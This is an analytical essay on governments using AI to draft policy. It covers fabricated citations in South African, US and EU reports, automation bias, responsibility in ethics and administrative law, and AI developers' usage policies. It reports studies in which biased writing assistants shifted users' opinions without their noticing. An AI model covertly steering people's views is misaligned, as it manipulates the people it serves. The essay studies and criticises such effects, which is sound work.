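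Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He later told members of parliament that his department had learned of the problem from the media. Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that the department's internal checks had missed the fake citations and that Malatsi acknowledged a lack of disclosure about the use of AI to compile the references.

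The department suspended two officials, whom it has not named, while it investigated. SABC News' *Malatsi expects revised AI policy report within weeks* still described them as suspended when a new advisory panel was about to report. The revised policy has to go through Cabinet and public comment again. In the middle of the year the department aimed to reach Cabinet by November 2026, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). By November the target was March 2027, and officials due to brief a parliamentary committee on the redraft told it that they had no mandate to do so, as iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* reports. Even if the department meets the new date, the policy will have been delayed by about a year.

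Another South African department, Home Affairs, had the same trouble in the same week. News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration that Cabinet had already approved, according to iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*. The department announced in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that it was suspending two senior officials and had hired two law firms, one to handle the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. The department withdrew the reference list but kept the policy, because the body of the paper didn't cite any of the references. Somebody had apparently generated the list and attached it afterwards.

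In May 2025 the Trump administration published a "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies and credited others to the wrong authors or journals. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web addresses contained a marker that often indicates ChatGPT use. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained AI-fabricated sources. German researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of those reports were wrong. iAfrica describes both cases, relying on the Washington Post and Der Spiegel. Fabricated citations have also appeared in consultants' reports for governments and in US grant notices that became the subject of a court ruling.

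The number of fake references doesn't predict the consequences very well. One South African policy was dropped over six of them, while another policy with over 100 lost only its reference list. The American report stayed in use after a quick correction.

### What a spot check would have found

Suppose someone in the communications department had picked ten of the 67 references at random and looked them up. Six were fabricated and 61 were real, so the chance of picking ten real ones is

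(61 ÷ 67) × (60 ÷ 66) × … × (52 ÷ 58) ≈ 0.36

The spot check would therefore have found at least one fake about 64 per cent of the time. The chance rises quickly with more checks, but depends a lot on how many fakes there are:

| References checked | Chance of finding a fake if 6 of 67 are fabricated | Chance if only 1 of 67 is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 15% |
| 20 | 89% | 30% |
| 30 | 98% | 45% |
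| 67 | 100% | 100% |

The ENISA report had a lower error rate. A reader checking ten of its footnotes would have had about a 42 per cent chance of finding a wrong one, and a reader checking 20 about a 67 per cent chance.

These figures assume that the checker picks references at random. A reviewer who knows the subject will be tempted to look up the ones that seem familiar, which are the most likely to be real. A spot check can also show that a list contains fakes without finding them all. Checking 20 of South Africa's references would have found about two of the six fakes on average, so finding even one fake is a reason to check every reference.

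For a document going to a Cabinet, checking everything from the start makes more sense. At five minutes each, checking 67 references takes about five and a half hours.

### What a clean reference list leaves open

If somebody had spent those five and a half hours and replaced the six fake references with real articles, the content of South Africa's draft policy would have stayed the same. In the week before the withdrawal, the technology investor Stafford Masie published an open letter warning that the draft put governance ahead of investment in infrastructure and risked "regulating away" the country's part in the global AI economy, TechCentral reports. Masie may be wrong, but checking references would not settle how a country should divide its effort between oversight and data centres.

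Nor would looking up every study in the homelessness memo turn up a reason for its weights, or the shortage of caseworkers.

A fabricated citation shows that at least one claim went into the draft without anyone opening its source, and the same may be true of the claims with real sources. A clean reference list is much weaker evidence that someone did read the sources, because it shows only that the works exist. It will probably become weaker still. Models that can search the web have less need to invent references, and software can check the rest automatically, so a department could publish an accurate bibliography without any of its staff having read the articles.

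The Department of Home Affairs was probably right that its fake references didn't affect its immigration policy. But this is an odd defence, because it means the reference list supported nothing in the paper, even though it may have reassured Cabinet members.

### Why reviewers approve too easily

Anyone with a search engine could have caught these fakes, and in South Africa several layers of officials and ministers had the chance to. A reviewer who knows that six other people will see the document can easily assume one of them has checked it. Machine-drafted text gives reviewers further reasons to approve too soon.

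*Risk Regulation of Generative AI* (Lamchek and Trieu, 2026) gives the best description of ordinary office practice. It draws on interviews with 14 people involved in trials of Microsoft's Copilot at two large Australian government units. Thirteen used Copilot themselves, and ten helped manage its risks. The agencies could not take the product apart or modify it, so they relied mainly on users to check what it wrote. No interviewee mentioned a safeguard that was anyone's responsibility but the user's.

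Most of them rated the risk of spreading false information as low, because they used Copilot for things they could easily verify, such as summaries of meetings they had attended. This is sensible and consistent with Ascher's rule. But some conceded that people under pressure might skip the check. One imagined an official who gets hundreds of emails a day from the public and lets Copilot write and send the replies without reading them. Others said that correcting Copilot's output could take so long that using it was "much more of a hassle".

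Lamchek and Trieu also notice a change in how people search. With an ordinary search engine, people choose the terms, scan the results, decide which pages to trust and read them, and they can catch a mistake at any of these stages. A model gives them the finished answer, so they have only one chance to catch mistakes.

The reviewer may not know that a model was involved. Many interviewees had never seen an AI label on an important document such as a briefing note, and one said that a label was "not a good look". The study is small, its interviews date from May and June 2024, and it reports what people said about their checking rather than how well they did it.

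Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which had taught them to question its advice. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the doctors who saw correct recommendations.

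It isn't clear, though, that people defer more to machines than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had just shaken the Dutch government. But the result fits everyday office experience, where people also approve a respected colleague's draft with little checking. Even if people defer to both equally, more drafts will get through with little checking when a model produces far more of them than the colleague did.

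Better models could also make checking worse. Lamchek and Trieu raise the possibility that a model which is right more often is more hazardous, because people learn to trust it. Suppose an old model gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong, and wary reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 10 reach the minister. A new model gets only 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 10 per cent of the errors, so nine reach the minister. The new model makes a fifth as many errors, but almost as many get through. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how fast reviewers relax in real offices.

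A first draft also acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. If the memo gives the worst off a weight of 0.2, a reviewer who cares about them may raise it to 0.3 and feel they have made a real change. If the extra 0.1 comes out of the weight for people helped, supportive housing still ranks last. Without the draft, the same reviewer might have chosen 0.6, which puts supportive housing first.

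Co-writing experiments suggest that a model can shift what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved towards it too.

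Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*) and found the same sort of shift. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. This suggests that a notice telling staff to be careful is a weak main safeguard for a department. The participants were members of the public writing short pieces with no career at stake, and an official with 20 years in housing may be harder to sway. On the other hand, the participants did some of the writing themselves, whereas a reviewer of a machine-drafted memo may do none.

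Analysts often discover that an argument doesn't work by writing it out. An analyst who has to type "the city will hire 28 caseworkers" is likely to wonder where the city will find them. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." One of the Australian interviewees called writing "a valuable way to shape your thoughts", and another worried about a flood of documents that were all slightly wrong.

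In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays, a third with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of the 18 who had no tools. This is early evidence from a small study of essays, and being able to quote a text isn't the same as understanding it. But an official who has to explain to a minister why option B ranks above option C faces a harder task than quoting a sentence.

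### Whether the usual remedies work

One remedy is for the reviewer to write down their own view before opening the draft. For the homelessness memo, this could be five lines on the option they expect to favour, the criterion they care about most and the most likely obstacle. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a similar approach with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the design made people think before they could use the advice, for instance by asking for their own decision first, they followed bad advice less often than when it simply showed an explanation alongside the advice. People liked the designs that made them think less than the simpler ones, and those designs mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

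Writing five lines takes about ten minutes, so even a modest benefit justifies the time. But the reviewer can become anchored to their own note too, and reject a draft that contains a better idea. The note also does little for a reviewer who knows nothing about homelessness and has no view to record, and such a person probably shouldn't be the only reviewer.

Another remedy is to ask the model for rival drafts, each making the best case for a different option. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. However, each question had one right answer, and the judges could see which of the debaters'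 quotations came from the story.

A choice between rent subsidies and supportive housing has no single correct answer, but rival drafts make the trade-off visible. An official who reads a good case for each will see that one is based on how many people are helped and the other on how badly off they are, and can ask the mayor which matters more. But three drafts also contain three times as many claims to check, and reviewers are already short of time. They can save time by asking for one-page rivals and fully checking only the draft that goes forward. Rivals from one model may also share its blind spots, so all three could omit the need to hire caseworkers.

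An office can also appoint a reviewer to object, but the evidence for this is discouraging if the reviewer doesn't believe the objections. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups in which one person was assigned to argue the other side with groups in which one person really believed it. The real dissenter stimulated more original thinking. One likely reason is that people easily discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it. If so, they would probably discount a model's objections too, although a model can list 20 in a minute and one may be useful.

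Someone who actually disagrees with the draft is a better checker. If the memo favours rent subsidies, the manager of the city's shelters will read it more closely than a colleague from the same team, and will know which figures to doubt. The manager has their own interests, so the city shouldn't let them decide, but they can still find real mistakes. In South Africa, a civil rights group and a news site looked up the references after the department and the Cabinet had let them through.

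## What makes a person responsible, in ethics and in law

After South Africa's Cabinet approved an AI policy with fabricated references, the communications department suspended two officials. Whether they deserved it depends on what they did, what they knew, and what people mean by "responsible".

### Causing an outcome, explaining it and paying for it

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes a captain who gets drunk and loses his ship. As captain, he is responsible for his passengers' safety. He claims that winter storms were responsible for the loss, but a court finds him criminally responsible. "Responsible" means something different each time, and people arguing about AI easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

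With a machine-drafted policy, it helps to separate causing an outcome, being answerable for the reasons behind it, and being liable to sanction. Suppose the city adopts the rent subsidies in the homelessness memo and pays for them by ending its night patrols, and a man who has slept rough for ten years freezes to death. The causes include the memo's weights, the official who forwarded it, the council's vote and the frost. The people answerable are those who owe others a reason for the city's choice, and the people liable to sanction are those who could fairly lose their jobs, or an election, because of it.

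Someone can be in one of these positions without being in the others. A driver who faints without warning and crashes has caused the crash but doesn't deserve punishment. An employer may have to pay for damage that a careless employee caused. A retired minister may have to explain an old decision to a public inquiry that has no power to punish anyone.

A language model can be one of the causes of an outcome. But it can't be accountable, because the reasons it gives afterwards don't reliably show how it produced a draft, and nobody can demote it or vote it out. Anyone assigning accountability therefore has to look for a person.

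### How responsibility goes missing

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only if they know how the machine behaves and can control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming them would be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

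Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes a difficulty in government similar to the one that learning machines raise, and calls it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about it, or the whole organisation, which excuses every individual. Thompson would rather ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He doesn't accept the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, or a plea of ignorance from an official who ought to have known.

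A language model makes Thompson's search harder. In an office of human analysts, a patient investigator might find the person who decided that families should come before people on the street, and ask why. If a model wrote the first draft, the investigator may find only a prompt for "a balanced comparison of three options".

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand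 in conditions they had little practice handling because of the automation. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

South Africa's suspended officials are only a partial match, because the references were easy to check and whoever had that job had plenty of control. The match would be closer if the officials had been given only an hour to check the references, or if nobody had told them that a model had produced the list.

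Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask instead when people do have control. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, but its two conditions for control also apply fairly well to AI drafting.

Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The city could test this by telling the model that the mayor cares most about the worst off and checking whether it ranks supportive housing higher. It could also swap the names of the organisations that commented, which shouldn't change anything. GPT-6 Sol did badly on a similar test.

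Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person, in the chain from the system's design to its use, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An official would meet this condition if they knew what such drafts tend to leave out and expected a committee to question them about it. An engineer at the AI company might meet it too, but the engineer doesn't know about this city's 12 caseworkers. For policy work, the person probably needs to understand the institution as well as the model.

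A draft can meet one condition without meeting the other. A model's drafts might match the mayor's values perfectly even though nobody in the office understands how the model works, and the city would then have no warning when the drafts stopped matching those values.

### Whether adopting a draft closes the gap

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that act by themselves. A memo has no effect until someone with authority chooses to adopt it. That official may not have been able to predict what the draft would contain, but they could read it before signing, whereas nobody can review a self-driving car's next swerve in advance. They also knew, or should have known, that such drafts contain judgements nobody in the office made. So an official who adopts a machine's draft is as responsible for it as one who adopts a colleague's, and there is no responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There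 Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion on more general grounds, arguing that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

This reply is convincing for an official who has read a four-page memo. It is harder to apply to one who receives 400 pages at one o'clock and signs them at five, which allows 36 seconds a page. At 300 words a page, the official would have to read 500 words a minute, about twice the normal adult speed, without stopping to think.

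Suppose page 312 says that large depots matter more than small ones, as in the defence ministry example, and a fault at a small depot later injures someone. If the official could have asked for another week and didn't bother, they are to blame, because their ignorance of page 312 was their own doing. If their boss set the deadline and had sacked the last person who missed one, most of the blame belongs to the boss, and punishing the official would be an example of a moral crumple zone. If the official sensibly read only the summary and the riskiest chapters, and page 312 was in neither, nobody may have done anything wrong, but this can happen with human drafts too.

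The reply does quite well on blame, but it does worse when the committee asks for the reason behind page 312, which the official never read. The official could study the question now and find an excellent reason to keep the policy, but that wouldn't be the reason the ministry adopted it. If a colleague had written page 312, the committee could at least call that colleague to explain it.

A government that exposes some people to more risk than others owes them a justification. If an official signs a draft without reading it, those people know whom to blame but still don't have that justification. This wouldn't matter much after a car crash, because the victims mostly want compensation and safer roads and don't need the driver's reasons for looking at his phone.

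### What American courts ask of the person who signs

Long before language models, judges had to decide whether a signature is enough. In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the evidence, an acting secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agents alleged that he signed it without hearing or reading any of the evidence or argument.

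In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that a hearing is not proper unless the official who decides the case considers the evidence and arguments. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear," using "hear" in that sense. The Secretary of Agriculture didn't have to sit through the testimony, and assistants could sift and analyse it for him, but he couldn't leave the considering to them.

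The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into the record of about 10,000 pages from time to time, taken the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the case with his staff. The Supreme Court struck down his order in 1938 for a different reason: the agents never had a fair chance to answer the government's case.

When the dispute returned in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said nobody should have questioned the Secretary about his thinking. Courts don't examine judges on how carefully they read the papers, and the Court thought administrators deserved the same respect. Officials still have a duty to consider the evidence, but their opponents usually can't question them about whether they did.

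*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) makes exceptions, allowing officials to be questioned after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or when the agency left no explanation that a court could review. Signing quickly is not enough. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a new head of the Food and Drug Administration had signed complicated rules on vitamins about two weeks after taking office, and the record behind them ran to tens of thousands of pages. The challengers argued that he couldn't possibly have considered it all, but the appeals court refused to let them question him. A court would probably also refuse to allow questioning of the official who had an afternoon to read 400 pages.

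### Reasons, and responsibility for the computer

American courts are much stricter about the reasons an agency publishes. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration repealed it because most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, which might not save many lives. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because, even if the agency was right about the belts, it had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

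Under *State Farm*, a court can set aside an agency's action if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. The court can't replace the agency's judgement with its own. Courts also generally judge an action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and don't accept reasons its lawyers come up with later, even if they are better.

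Suppose a federal agency issued the homelessness memo as a regulation. If the agency had left out people who have slept rough for years, even after several charities raised the omission in their comments, the regulation would be vulnerable in court for ignoring an important aspect of the problem. If the agency had instead given them a weight of 0.2 and included a paragraph on why families come first, a court would probably let the regulation stand. It would probably have accepted 0.6 too. Under this test, courts look for missing considerations and missing explanations, and leave the choice of weights to the agency.

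Courts have also ruled on agencies' use of computers. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the Environmental Protection Agency had used computer models of the electricity industry to help set pollution limits for coal-fired power stations. The appeals court accepted this and called computer modelling essential for some of the agency's work. But the court said the agency must publish the model's data and assumptions, consider comments on them and admit its uncertainties, and that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer".

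A language model doesn't fit these safeguards very well. The EPA could publish its assumptions about oil prices and electricity demand, and its opponents could argue for different ones. An agency that drafts with a language model can publish the prompt and the attached documents, but nobody can write down most of the assumptions the model absorbed in training. And "the agency" has thousands of staff, so it's unclear from the last safeguard which of them should be able to explain the draft.

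### Ministers, officials and software elsewhere

British law has long accepted that ministers don't personally make most of the decisions taken in their name. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the government had requisitioned a food factory during the war. A senior official signed the notice, and the owners objected that no minister had considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection because ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. In law, the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. The minister must also answer for giving an important decision to someone too junior to make it competently.

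The *Carltona* principle solves the problem of many hands by making the minister answer to Parliament for officials' decisions, but it doesn't ensure that the minister knows the answers. It also has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order that detained him, as the law required. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister who decides something personally is automatically taken to know everything that the officials know. By the same reasoning, if a model leaves a report's warning out of its summary, the minister can't be taken to know about the warning just because it is in the report.

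*Carltona* is about human officials and may not cover software that makes decisions itself. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament may have thought that *Carltona* wasn't enough, or may just have been careful. The question needn't arise if software only drafts the text and an official adopts it.

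An Australian case shows what can happen when a letter announces a decision that nobody made. The tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter saying he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid, the office told him he still owed interest. An officer had produced the letter by typing details into a computer template, and had not decided to waive anything.

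In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to keep up with automation and that officials shouldn't be able to disown something that looks exactly like a decision by pointing to what they were or weren't thinking.

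Kerr's worry is reasonable. An official who lets Copilot answer the public's emails and doesn't read the replies could be making promises that the agency is free to break. A signed policy is less exposed to this problem, because signing it is at least a decision to adopt it. But under the majority's test, an agency can benefit when its officials read carelessly.

### The Transportation Department's plan

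In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write most of the text of its regulations. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes the plan and the legal objections to it. Officials apparently believed that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the department's general counsel said that producing a draft rule with it should take no more than 20 minutes. He added that the rules didn't have to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough", and that the department was "flooding the zone". Some staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading.

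One person could generate 24 draft rules in an eight-hour day at 20 minutes each. If each draft had 300 pages of 300 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 144 hours.

Ascher argues that an agency can't lawfully rubber-stamp a draft like this. It has to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments, avoid prejudging the important questions, and fully defend any model it relies on. Someone therefore has to confirm independently that the reasoning is sound, which might take as much human judgement as an ordinary rule does. Ascher calls the argument reasonable but untested. It still seems untested, since no court appears to have ruled on a regulation written under the plan, and it isn't publicly clear whether the department has issued any.

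The department would have a decent defence. It could say Gemini is a writing tool, like a word processor, and that the published reasons are the department's own because a senior official adopted them. Under *Morgan*, assistants may sift the evidence, and the 1941 ruling makes it hard to ask the official how much they read. *Morgan* also concerned a hearing that a statute required, so it is debatable how strictly it applies to ordinary regulations.

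The general counsel's remarks would embarrass the department in court. Opponents could cite them as evidence of bad faith and ask to question officials. But wanting a quick draft isn't the same as planning to adopt a bad rule, and a judge would probably prefer to look for errors in the rule itself. The plan might well produce many errors, and each would give opponents an ordinary *State Farm* argument, regardless of who or what wrote the sentence.

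### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

A case decided in August 2026 roughly followed that pattern. Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. Three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ones. Congress set aside another $35 million for abstinence education.

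In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled most of the existing grants and published new conditions. Programmes had to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. They also had to avoid "normalizing" sexual activity among minors. Two counties and two non-profits sued, and on 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues.

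The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) applies the *State Farm* test and finds the policy likely to fail it in several ways. Some conditions were so vague that grantees couldn't tell how to comply. The department hadn't dealt with the evidence so far, which suggested that teaching only abstinence doesn't generally reduce teenage pregnancy. It had also changed course sharply from earlier years without acknowledging or explaining the change. In its own notice, it admitted a "near absence" of educational standards on body literacy anywhere in the country, which is hard to reconcile with a law that reserves most of the money for proven methods.

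The fabricated citations come up in that discussion of body literacy. A lawyer for the plaintiffs looked up the seven articles the notices cited and said in a sworn declaration that five couldn't be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist" or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The journalism site Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that one of the real articles, which the department had cited on how adolescents make decisions, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

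It is easy to read more into the ruling than the court decided:

| Question | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Did the department act unreasonably? | Probably, on the evidence so far |
| Did the policy break the law that funds the programme? | Parts of it appear to, but the court left this open |
| Did AI produce the citations? | No finding, only that they look typical of AI |
| May an agency draft with AI? | Not decided |
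| Must the department restore the cancelled grants? | Not for now, because another court may have to decide |

HealthDay (2026) gives the citations too large a role when it reports that the judge blocked the changes because officials had backed them with studies that appear not to exist. The citations take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and the judge would probably have blocked the policy without them. Even if every reference had been real and relevant, the department would still have failed to explain why every grantee had to teach body literacy, or why it was abandoning methods it had funded for years.

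The court's treatment of the department's lawyers matters more for machine-drafted policy. At the hearing, the lawyers said not every programme would have to focus on abstinence or body literacy, and grantees could discuss sex as long as they did so in an age-appropriate way. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but they were "proposed by counsel, not the agency", and the published notices didn't contain them. An official who signs a draft unread and works out a justification after someone sues is in much the same position, because even a good justification comes too late for that decision.

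The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) binds the department, its employees and its agents until a final ruling. Judge Cooper didn't need to find out who had written the footnotes or who had approved them. The department has had to defend its reasons, but the ruling doesn't identify anyone who chose body literacy or can explain the choice.

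Winning hasn't yet helped the grantees much. In *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*, Langreo (2026) quotes one of them, the charity Children's Aid, as saying that the ruling doesn't restore its $936,700-a-year grant. The plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to hold the programme's funds, and Georgetown Law's list of filings showed no further opinion by 22 September. A few days later, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that about $100 million was still unspent with less than a week left in the financial year, and that a decision on the cancelled grants was expected soon.

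On the last day of that year, HHS awarded the consulting firm Guidehouse a contract worth up to $86.1 million for adolescent services and training. Hennepin County is challenging the award separately, and public records don't show whether the money came from the cancelled grants, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds*.

### What a court can and can't see

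Judges can compare a published explanation with the evidence, notice what it leaves out and refuse to accept a replacement. In *Hennepin County*, this worked within about five weeks of the lawsuit, on a limited record and without anyone admitting to using AI.

But somebody has to sue, and they need a decision to challenge. HHS argued that the lawsuit was premature because it hadn't awarded any grants under the new conditions. The court disagreed, because the notices already disqualified some applicants and committed the department to its new criteria. A briefing note to a minister does neither, so most machine-drafted analysis will never come before a judge. Some countries also have weaker requirements for explaining decisions. English law, for example, imposes no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes and some court rulings require them in particular situations.

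Even when a case reaches a court, a language model is very good at writing the explanations the court will examine. HHS lost largely because its notices lacked them. A model could have written several pages in a minute, acknowledging the change of policy, discussing the studies on abstinence and giving a reason for every condition. Some conditions might still have conflicted with the law that funds the programme, but the others would have been much harder to challenge.

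The department may get the chance to try. Another judge had already struck down an earlier version of the policy in October 2025, partly because it lacked a reasoned explanation, and HHS put much of that version into the 2026 notices. An agency that loses for lack of reasons can usually try again with better ones. This is sensible if the ruling makes officials reconsider the policy, but less so if they only prompt an AI for new reasons.

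Courts sometimes look behind the reasons officials give. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for another department to ask for it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back to his department.

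A prompt could be evidence of the same kind. "List the strongest reasons for requiring body literacy" suggests more strongly than "Does the evidence support requiring body literacy?" that somebody had already made up their mind. Neither prompt would settle the matter, since officials may have good reasons that they never type into a chatbot. US agencies normally leave internal drafts and discussions out of the record that they give to a court, and would probably treat prompts the same way. The challengers would then have to show signs of bad faith before they could see the prompt, even though the prompt might be the only such sign.

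## What AI developers and consultancies accept responsibility for

Judges review the agency that issued a policy, but rarely the companies whose tools or reports went into it. Several companies may be involved. The consultancy Accenture helped to build Redbox, the drafting tool British officials used until 2025, which ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AlgorithmWatch. If Redbox left a warning out of a summary, the minister would have seen only the official's name, though the cause might have been the model, the instructions added by the tool's builders, or the official's own prompt.

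Companies decide in advance, in their policies and contracts, how much responsibility they will accept for such a mistake. AI developers accept almost none, and consultancies accept somewhat more.

### Which uses need a human reviewer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a usage policy that limits what customers may do with the company's models. All three require human review of some decisions, but none lists policy drafting among them.

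OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, migration and essential government services. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. A city would break this rule if it let a model cancel people's rent subsidies without review, but it could ask a model whether to abolish the whole subsidy programme, as long as somebody reviewed the answer before acting on it. OpenAI doesn't define "review", so an official who skims a 400-page analysis in an afternoon might satisfy the rule.

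Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, have the authority to change it, and remain responsible for its accuracy. The customer must also tell the affected individual that AI was involved. These duties cover recommendations about particular people, such as who qualifies for a benefit or which applicant gets a flat. Anthropic exempts internal drafting, research and analysis that isn't the final recommendation, and business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates this version to 12 November 2026. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that reached consumers.

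A city that uses Claude to choose between two applicants for one flat needs a qualified reviewer and has to tell both applicants that it is using AI. Neither requirement applies if the city uses Claude to write a memo that gives the worst off a weight of 0.2, even if several hundred people lose their chance of a flat as a result. This distinction is defensible because someone still has to adopt the memo, but it means that stricter rules apply to decisions that affect fewer people.

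Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) similarly prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights when they are made without human supervision. The rule for one Google research tool, Co-Scientist, is much stricter. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar customers from using the tool's suggestions without "active review, validation, verification, meaningful modification, and adaptation". A developer could apply the same rule to policy drafts.

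Some other rules affect policy papers less directly. OpenAI's ban on lobbying shouldn't affect an official advising a minister, but it probably covers a landlords' association that asks ChatGPT for a paper to persuade the council. OpenAI also requires its approval for national security uses, so a defence ministry might need approval for a draft about depot inspections. Anthropic bans submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", which could apply to a consultant who hides the use of Claude from a client. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual accounts outside Europe, forbid presenting output as human-written when it was not.

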